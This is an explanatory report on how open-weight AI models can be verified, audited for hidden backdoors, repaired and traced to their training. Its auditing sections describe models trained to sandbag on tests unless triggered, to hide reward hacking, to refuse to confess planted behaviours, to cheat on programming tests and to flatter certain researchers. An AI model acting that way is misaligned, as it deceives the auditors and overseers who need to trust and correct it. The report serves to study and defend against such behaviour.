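Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers write a mathematical "world model" of how the AI system affects its surroundings and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then have to prove that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. They argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards and should ask at least as much of AI systems that become equally critical. Above a certain level of risk, developers would have to provide the evidence that their systems are safe.

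In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the post that drew those comments, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only around 20% of the risk to software.

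He also doubts that anyone can build accurate enough world models. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people would seem to require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a person has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the initial state of what it simulates. A multi-year project at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain.

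Another commenter called this a straw man, because the proposals include narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating the human body. Dickson also criticises an earlier proposal by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Asked whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely, he said he was focused on protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware. An untrusted AI could also submit a design with a proof that it meets a given specification, which a simple trusted program could check.

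This reply is persuasive about infrastructure, but accepting it means largely giving up on proving things about the AI itself. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace other work on AI safety.

Both sides expect AI to help with the proving, and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, supports that expectation. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding tool, and it solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner. Dickson doubts that AI will help soon enough with the modelling and the specification. Vibecheck was given both, so its result doesn't address that doubt.

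His last objection applies much less to models whose weights are published. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof refers to the model that is answering, since the company could run a different one. But anyone who downloads a model can compare its hash with the one in the proof and rerun the proof. They would still have to trust their own hardware and the software that runs the model.

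### Turning explanations into proofs

Another approach is to replace the network with a program that is easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes an automated method for converting a network trained to add numbers into a Python program that does the same. The researchers translated the program into Dafny, a language for verified software, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Users could then run the program instead of the network. But addition has a short, exact definition, and nobody has a comparable program or definition for what a language model does.

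*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) leaves the network unchanged and uses an explanation of how it works to shorten the proof. The paper studies tiny single-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a list. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million, and each extra position in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64.

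An explanation can make most of these runs unnecessary. Suppose researchers find that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies that number to the output. A program can check both steps directly in the weights and calculate how much everything else could interfere. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method in general as a program V(θ, E) that takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A wrong explanation can make the bound less useful but not false, because the program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't account for.

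Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding of a network leads to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The method is therefore also a strict test of an explanation, which most interpretability tools lack. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since developed the method further.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation of a network always leaves small errors with no pattern anyone can describe, and superposition would probably add many more in a larger model. Suppose there are 100 errors, each able to raise or lower a score by 0.1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 1. But a proof has to cover the case where they all push the score the wrong way and change it by 10, which can make the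 bound useless.

The bounds also concern average accuracy. A proof that the network is right on at least 99% of the 16.8 million lists leaves room for about 168,000 mistakes, and one is enough for a backdoor. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases, which would let them treat the remainders as random. That could make the method practical for larger models and for accidental faults, but it would be a poor defence against sabotage, because an attacker can arrange for the remainders to line up on exactly one input.

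## Do auditors with the weights find more than auditors with an API?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model has no backdoor, so auditors have to search for one. Customers of a closed model have only black-box access, usually through an API, the interface that passes their queries to the company's servers. Auditors with white-box access have the weights, so they can also train the model further and compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in any number in the model. Researchers disagree about how much this extra access helps. Some have tested it with auditing games, in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another looks for it.

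### The argument for more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone are a poor basis for an audit. Auditors have to guess which inputs to test, and their guesses often miss backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's own explanations don't solve these problems, because they often don't match how it reached its answers.

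An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, alter the activations directly, or fine-tune the model to test whether an ability that seems to be missing is only dormant. Casper and colleagues add that internal evidence can sometimes suggest that a flaw is absent, whereas a query can only reveal one. For example, if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be pandering to the user's claimed politics. Auditors will rarely get this result, though, since a capable model probably does represent what the user has said. A probe can also fail because it targets the wrong concept, as the first Othello probes did.

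In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor who blogs as mathbabe argues that an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and that finding out why is a job for engineers. Mathbabe can use the company's records of how the system treated real people instead of guessing at inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also defends queries as the minimum an audit needs, because they show how the system behaves in practice. A weight file doesn't include the filters and instructions a company may add around its model.

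Records work well for finding harms that occur in ordinary use, such as discrimination against a group of patients, but they don't help find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Mathbabe gets these records from companies or through regulators, so even this black-box auditor has more information than an API customer.

### Finding a planted behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model discovered this. We can't tell from one exercise with four teams how much each kind of access contributed, because teams also differ in skill and luck. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

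Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which they could run thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model with various tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

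With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. An auxiliary model wrote varied prompts that made the audited model continue a raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with chosen words. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with stronger training against confessing.

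For example, one model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. Auditors found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 when they also had a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 when they prompted the model to continue raw texts.

White-box tools sometimes found relevant evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might have used the same evidence better.

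The agent succeeded without access to training data, but its best tools made the models reveal something about their training. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When one of these tools made that model write users' messages, it generated messages from fictional users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also relies on models reproducing their training data.

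Calling these results "black-box" makes them look more favourable to API customers than they are. Users of a chat window can't choose the first words of the model's answer or remove the chat format, and API customers can do so only if the company allows it. Anyone who runs the weights can do both. So having the weights may be useful to an auditor partly because she can prompt the model in any way, even if she never looks at its activations.

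The agent also had two advantages that real auditors don't have. It could safely assume that each model had something hidden in it, and there were no clean models for it to flag by mistake.

### Models that hide their abilities

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) included honest models in a game about sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one could (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, imitated a much weaker model on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, but two of these had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead the auditors. The three or four auditors received the weights but not the training data.

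In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours but could not train the models or use gradients. They classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than they would have averaged by tossing a coin. They suspected all three honest models and said they were confident that Cedar, one of the other two, was the only one fit for release.

The auditors had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, which didn't expose Cedar because its wrong answers looked like the weaker model's honest mistakes. The white-box evidence was better than the conversations. Linear probes for deception flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives in other models, so the auditors couldn't tell when to trust the probes and didn't rely on them.

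In the second phase, the auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and looked for a jump in scores. This exposed Cedar as a sandbagging model. Later analysis showed that it would have exposed Oak too, but the auditors ran out of time. An honest model also improved by ten percentage points on one test, so the auditors continued to suspect it. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning on one example therefore worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

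The rules made the auditors' task easier by barring the opposing team from training its models to defeat white-box detectors, which a real attacker could do. They also made it harder by barring the auditors from working out which public models they were examining. Yew, a model that wasn't sandbagging, was a copy of a trusted reference model the auditors already had, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, though the scoring rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate. Comparing the two weight files would probably have revealed the copy. The game also had only one team of auditors and five models, too few to give reliable detection rates.

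### When the model won't explain itself

Talking to a model is most useful when it can describe its own hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that readily described their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the value of white-box access. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

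They also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information about the model's answer that the tool's output adds to the input, the earlier decisions and any explanation, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.01, the tool can improve accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what is in the prompt, I is zero and the tool can't help.

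When the model's explanations were honest, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradients, which require access to the weights, improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, even for simple rules in a small model. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients show which facts affect the decision, whereas the other tools mostly show which facts the prompt contains.

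*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI investigator finds an odd answer, edits the prompt in various ways, and collects 30 new answers to each version to see which edits make the oddity disappear. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the error, so the original names had caused it. An investigation like this costs about $1–2 and needs only the ability to query the model.

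The researchers then asked other models to predict the effects of such edits. Natural language autoencoders and other tools that read activations didn't help the models do this. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The same kinds of tool had helped auditors in games with planted behaviours, so those games may make the tools look more useful than they are. But the predictions were only about behaviours someone had already noticed, and an auditor may want a tool mainly for finding unnoticed ones.

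### What examiners have found in released models

An examiner can measure a model's abilities and political censorship through an API. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested for both in its evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models. NIST announced that CAISI's first report on DeepSeek found the company's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026, CAISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, on politically sensitive questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when answering in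 Chinese and 7% when answering in English.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the methods in more detail. CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

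All these findings came from the model's outputs, but having the weights made them more reliable. CAISI knew which version it was testing and didn't have to send its private test questions to Z.ai, and no hidden filter on the company's servers could change the results. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on safeguards.

Testing what the model would do after someone removed its safeguards does require the weights. CAISI notes that users who run the model themselves can remove the safeguards, but it didn't test a version without them. The report also doesn't describe any search for a backdoor.

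UK AISI and CAISI tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public, and reported their joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive hacking. The examiners therefore found what may be the most worrying result of these evaluations without needing published weights. The differences in the security of Qwen3-Coder's code also showed up in its outputs, and only Hirundo's attempt to remove them required the weights.

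CAISI is not neutral. When it published its first DeepSeek report, the US commerce secretary described the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Because the weights are published, a sceptic can run the public tests on the same weights and compare the results with CAISI's.

### Who can look?

Such a sceptic needs powerful hardware. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Just holding them in memory takes five H200s, one of the types of processor CAISI used for GLM-5.2. A company or university can rent these, but few individuals could afford to run them for weeks.

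Auditors also need white-box tools that work on the model they are examining. Zhong and colleagues chose a small Gemma model partly because other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools for it. Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders a company had released for Llama 3.3 70B. Someone examining a new model may have to train such tools first, which takes more computing power and expertise. Even UK AISI's specialists, who spent up to 240 person-hours on five models, misjudged three of them. So the number of people who download a model is a poor measure of how many can examine its internals.

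Black-box investigations take far fewer resources than white-box ones, and AI agents can already carry out many of them. If agents also become good at using white-box tools, far more people could use published weights to audit models.

### Access for chosen auditors

A company can let auditors use the weights without publishing them. Casper and colleagues suggest an API that would run the auditors' own analyses on the company's servers without letting them copy the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, under confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Nuclear safety provides a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit facilities.

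Some of this access already exists. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API, so auditors don't necessarily need a copy of the weights to use fine-tuning, the method that worked best in UK AISI's game. When CAISI compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, it measured the abilities of the first two with some safeguards switched off, which public users can't do.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work within the company. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. An embedded evaluator given this access could, for example, check the training data for poisoned examples, which someone who downloads an open-weight model can't do.

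But the company decides whom to admit and what to show them. Casper and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. People who download weights don't need permission to test them, publish their findings or try again years later with better tools.

The better arrangement depends partly on who might have planted a backdoor. If the suspect is an employee or an outsider who posted poisoned web pages, the company also wants to find the backdoor and has good reason to share its training data. If the suspect is the company itself, evaluators can't be sure that the data it shows them are complete. Outsiders with the weights can then at least examine the model without the company's help, although a capable developer may have hidden the backdoor too well for them to find.

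## Can a flaw found in released weights be fixed?

A developer can usually fix a flaw in software by changing a few lines, and app stores, package managers and automatic updates deliver the new version to users. To fix a flaw in a published model, somebody has to change the model's behaviour without knowing exactly which of its billions of weights cause the flaw. The repaired file then has to replace copies already on other people's machines.

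### Fine-tuning, pruning and editing

The repair that takes the least effort is to fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour. Backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment often survived this. When Choudhary and colleagues tried it on the image classifiers they had backdoored, it weakened the backdoor much more in some combinations of classifier and image dataset than in others, and they call it unreliable as a defence on its own.

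Once somebody has found the trigger, the developer can train the model on prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore one backdoor also removed others that the training data didn't cover. The paper therefore proposes that defenders plant a backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope of removing any unknown backdoors too. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a similar effect from adding extra data to a model and then removing it. Only one of its two removal methods made the model less useful.

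These results are encouraging, but a defender who never found the trigger can't test whether the treatment worked.

Pruning deletes neurons that hardly respond to ordinary inputs, because a backdoor may be using them. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports tests in which an active backdoor kept working over a wide range of pruning levels. It failed only after pruning had removed many neurons, and by then the model was also much less accurate on ordinary inputs.

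Editing changes selected weights directly. Zingg and colleagues note that existing methods let anyone correct a fact in a model within minutes. Faulty behaviour is harder to correct. When GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop it repeating itself, a third of the answers still ran to the length limit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists limiting side effects among the remaining work on knowledge editing.

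### Does unlearning remove anything?

Sometimes the flaw is something the model knows, such as private data or how to make a weapon. Unlearning is further training meant to remove such knowledge while leaving the rest of the model intact. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the data. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the model again and checking whether the knowledge returns.

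Knowledge that a model has unlearned usually comes back with further training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes tests by Łucki and colleagues in which a very small amount of training on unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge. They concluded that existing unlearning methods, like ordinary safety training, mainly obscure knowledge instead of removing it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared several methods on Llama 2. With three common ones, the model rapidly recovered what it had unlearned. The paper's own method resisted this recovery better, but not as well as retraining without the data.

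Unlearned knowledge can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring it back. A company that fine-tunes a repaired model for its own use could therefore undo the repair without noticing.

Access to a model's weights helps in checking such repairs. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured how much supposedly removed knowledge remained in the internal representations of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Attempts to recover the knowledge succeeded more often when more of it remained. Someone with the weights could use this measure to reject a superficial repair.

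Zingg and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch is the only way to be certain that a vulnerability is gone. Retraining a large model after every discovery costs too much. If the flaw came from poisoned data, the developer also has to find and delete the poisoned documents, or the new model may acquire the same backdoor. Outsiders usually have neither the data nor the computing power to retrain the model. Even a model retrained on clean data may produce other unsafe answers, since it generates text that was not in its training data.

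### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the cryptographers who showed how to plant undetectable backdoors later worked on removing them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeps only the last three digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 300 + 400, a user picks a random number, say 512. She asks for 300 + 512, which gives 812, and for 400 − 512, which gives 888 because the program counts −112 as 888. She then asks for 812 + 888 and gets the correct answer, 700, without ever asking for 300 + 400.

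All three answers are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. If she repeats the procedure with 101 random numbers and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong only about 1% of the time, even if she doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

An attacker's errors aren't random, however. He could corrupt every sum that starts with 300, for instance. So when Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to models, they choose the questions so that each one, taken alone, is a random input. A model that is accurate on most inputs will probably answer each one correctly, whatever the backdoor does elsewhere.

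The method's simplest case is a task whose correct answers follow a linear rule, so they change at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of inputs. To answer a suspicious input, the method picks two random inputs on a line with it. If the inputs 4 and 6 steps away get the answers 9 and 13, the answer rises by 2 with each step, so the answer to the suspicious input should be 1. The method repeats this with other lines and takes the median, which limits the effect of a few bad answers. It never gives the suspicious input to the model, so a trigger in that input can't activate a backdoor.

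The guarantee covers every input, including one the attacker chose. With overwhelming probability, the result lies within a set distance of a clean function's answer, and that function depends only on the task, not on the suspect model. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate on average and the task has the right structure. The defender can check the accuracy with a modest number of test cases but usually has to assume the structure.

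The required accuracy can be very high, because extending a line magnifies errors. If the answers in the example were 9.1 and 12.9, each off by only 0.1, the estimate would be 1.5 instead of 1. The magnification grows with the number of values in the input. For an input with n values, the basic theorem guarantees an error of at most δ if the model's error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 values, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs to guarantee a result within 1 of the clean answer. A refined version magnifies errors less, provided any noise in the correct answers is not malicious.

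Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomial rules and some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the method can build an entire clean model. It uses the suspect model only to find which patterns in the input matter, then measures their strength from fresh data. But if the correct answers have no structure at all, the researchers prove that cleaning a model this way is no easier than training a new one.

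Nobody has shown that language has a structure that would make this work, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Their methods need only queries to the model, so publishing the weights gives a defender no advantage here, though the researchers suggest that future methods might do better by using the weights.

### Getting the repair to users

Even a perfect repair would help only the people who install it. Zingg and colleagues point out that there is no established channel for delivering patches to models. People who run a model offline may never hear of an update, and those who have fine-tuned it may find that the update doesn't fit the altered weights or breaks their existing setup. Anyone with a fine-tuned version would probably have to start again from the repaired base model, as would anyone who had built on that version.

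The developer can't recall the old files either. Old versions of software also stay in circulation, but they mainly endanger the people who run them, and those people have good reason to update. The same is true of a backdoor that steals its users' passwords. But a model that will help someone make a biological weapon endangers other people. The person misusing it wants the flaw, so he has no reason to install the patch, and other users' updates don't affect his copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards much more easily than customers of a closed model can.

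A company that keeps its weights private can replace the model for all its customers at once, or filter the model's answers. But customers can't check what has changed, and fixing one customer's problem could break something another customer relied on.

A hospital that has tested one version of an open-weight model can keep using it for years, and nobody else can alter or withdraw that copy. The hospital can also repair it without waiting for the developer, as Hirundo says it did with Qwen3-Coder. If nobody can remove a flaw from the weights, a filter outside the model may still contain it. The monitor in the *SilentCall* experiment blocked every malicious command although the backdoor was still there. A developer can't force anyone else to run such a filter, but an organisation can require it on its own machines. Careful users of open weights therefore have more control over their own safety,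 but little protection from what others do with the same model.

### Safeguards that are meant to last

Developers can't fix every copy of a model after release, so some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive it. Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard take almost as many resources as retraining the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests training against a wider range of tampering, but warns that methods applied after the main training may never be able to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

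Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it calls the available techniques immature overall. But Zingg and colleagues cite work showing that attackers who know how a filter works can get poisoned data past it, so publishing the whole training pipeline could weaken one of the few lasting safeguards.

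A developer may still want the filtered knowledge for trusted customers, such as vaccine researchers, and training a second large model for them is expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both versions from one training run. They add small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject:

output = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

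where h is the layer's input, each E is a module, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Before publishing the model, the developer would delete the module from the file. Switching it off would not be enough, because anyone could switch it on again.

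The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and on small collections about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured what each model knew about a subject with

compute ratio = C(model) / C(baseline)

where C(baseline) is the training an ordinary model received, and C(model) is how much of it that model needed to predict text on the subject as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means that the knowledge is intact. The modular models closely matched models trained on filtered data, both in what they kept and in what they lacked. They also resisted fine-tuning much better than a model treated with an unlearning method, which regained most of what it had lost.

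Real training data rarely come with complete labels, so the researchers also removed half the labels. Filtering then missed much of the sensitive text, and its average ratio for the unwanted subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. The modular model's ratio was probably lower because the labelled examples had already made each module specialise, so similar unlabelled text mostly updated the same module.

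A ratio of 0.60 means that the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Much of that ability comes from general knowledge of English and scientific writing, so the ratio may understate how much specialised knowledge the model lacks. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between models trained with and without the specialised data widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They caution that predicting text may not fully reflect what a model can do, and they did not test whether the models could help with a dangerous task.

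Their fine-tuning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, roughly an eightieth of the original text on each subject. They expect that a more determined effort would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. They tested only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Some knowledge may be impossible to separate, because making vaccines and making weapons require some of the same biology.

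Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that modular training may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic had collaborated on the research, so his assessment is not independent. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) pursues a similar idea in models already divided into specialised parts, called experts. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that researchers have shown such separation only at small scale. It also warns that users can restore removed knowledge through the prompt if the model learns well from what it reads there. A model that never saw the data would probably have the same weakness.

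All of these safeguards depend on the developer foreseeing the danger. They can keep known kinds of hazardous knowledge out of a model, but they can't repair a flaw discovered after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for developers to assess the harm open-weight models could do after malicious fine-tuning. This assessment can affect the decision to release only if the developer does it before publishing the weights.

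## Can a record of how a model was trained replace inspection?

If nobody can be sure what the finished weights will do, one alternative is to check how the developer made them. Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers.

### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had planted a backdoor in a compiler for the Unix operating system. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source code, because the compiler's binary still contained them and would insert them into later versions.

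Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explained how to detect such an attack with a second compiler. Suppose that A is the suspect compiler, s its published source code and T an unrelated compiler. The user compiles s twice:

B = c(s, T)

C = c(s, B)

where c(s, T) is the binary that T produces from s. B should do what the source code specifies, but its bits will usually differ from A's because T translates code in its own way. If A is honest, A and B do the same thing, so compiling s with either of them gives the same output. C should therefore match A bit for bit, and if it does, the source code accurately describes A. T doesn't have to be trustworthy in every respect, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this result.

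The check shows only that the source code and the binary match, so someone still has to read the source code. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the equivalent for a model is to retrain it from data with a verified origin. But retraining normally produces different weights even if the developer was honest, and training data are much harder to review than source code.

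### Hashes, signatures and published data

The easiest evidence to produce is a hash of the weights, which anyone can compute for a model of any size. But the user needs the genuine hash for comparison, and an attacker who sets up a fake download page can post a fake hash there too. A digital signature from the developer solves this, because an attacker can't forge it. According to flyingpenguin, signatures and control over who can publish under a developer's name solved the problem of altered copies years ago. They do solve it for people who use them, but Zingg and colleagues point out that not all users check hashes.

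Outsiders can search published training data for test questions that would inflate the model's scores. They can also check whether the published code manipulates the order in which the model sees its data, which Zingg and colleagues list as another way to poison a model. However, some developers publish only links to web pages, whose contents can change later. A dishonest developer could publish clean data and train on something else. To rule this out, someone has to show that the published data and code produced the weights.

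### Why the same training gives different weights

Retraining the model would be the obvious way to check that the recorded training produced its weights, but the same training can give different weights on different hardware. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and different types of graphics processor (GPU) divide such a sum differently among thousands of parallel threads. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models with the same software and random seed. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights, but runs on different types did not.

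The differences grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Two finished models can be about equally accurate overall but give very different answers to some inputs.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. To compute a × b + c, some machines round once and others round twice. Some machines treat numbers very close to zero as zero. Different chips can generate different random numbers from the same starting value, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data.

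An auditor who gets different weights therefore can't tell whether the developer cheated. One response, a 2021 method called proof-of-learning, is to accept small differences. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training, and an auditor reruns some of the steps between them and checks that the results are close enough. The method requires a lot of storage, which Srivastava and colleagues put at 2.78 gigabytes per step for GPT-2, a model with only 117 million parameters. They also cite several studies that forged such records by exploiting the tolerance for small differences.

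Forged training records are a particular problem when checking for backdoors. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) mainly addresses people who claim to have trained a model without doing the work, and it defines a dishonest forgery as one that takes less computing than the training did. A developer planting a backdoor does not need to save computing power. Donaghy and colleagues add that the method could miss a backdoor planted with only a few examples.

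### Making two runs match

Srivastava and colleagues instead made the auditor's weights match the developer's exactly. Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences between their results. For example, 3.1415 and 3.1416 both round to 3. But 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3, so the developer logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

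If the final weights still differ, the two parties can find the disputed step without comparing every saved version. They first compare hashes of the weights from halfway through training. If the hashes match, the disputed step is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the range this way, which takes at most 17 comparisons for 100,000 saved versions. A judge then has to rerun only a short stretch of the training.

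The method worked on three types of GPU, both for training ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million parameters) from scratch and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step. A dishonest developer could choose some of the rounding directions in the log. The researchers argue that this wouldn't let the developer plant a backdoor of its choice, but they say the risk needs more study. Users need at least one honest auditor who can afford to repeat the whole training run.

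Gensyn has gone further with OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Its software fixes the order of every sum and the rules for rounding, so NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors get exactly the same result. The company published the data, the code, a hash for each step and the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on their own computer and compare its hash with the published one.

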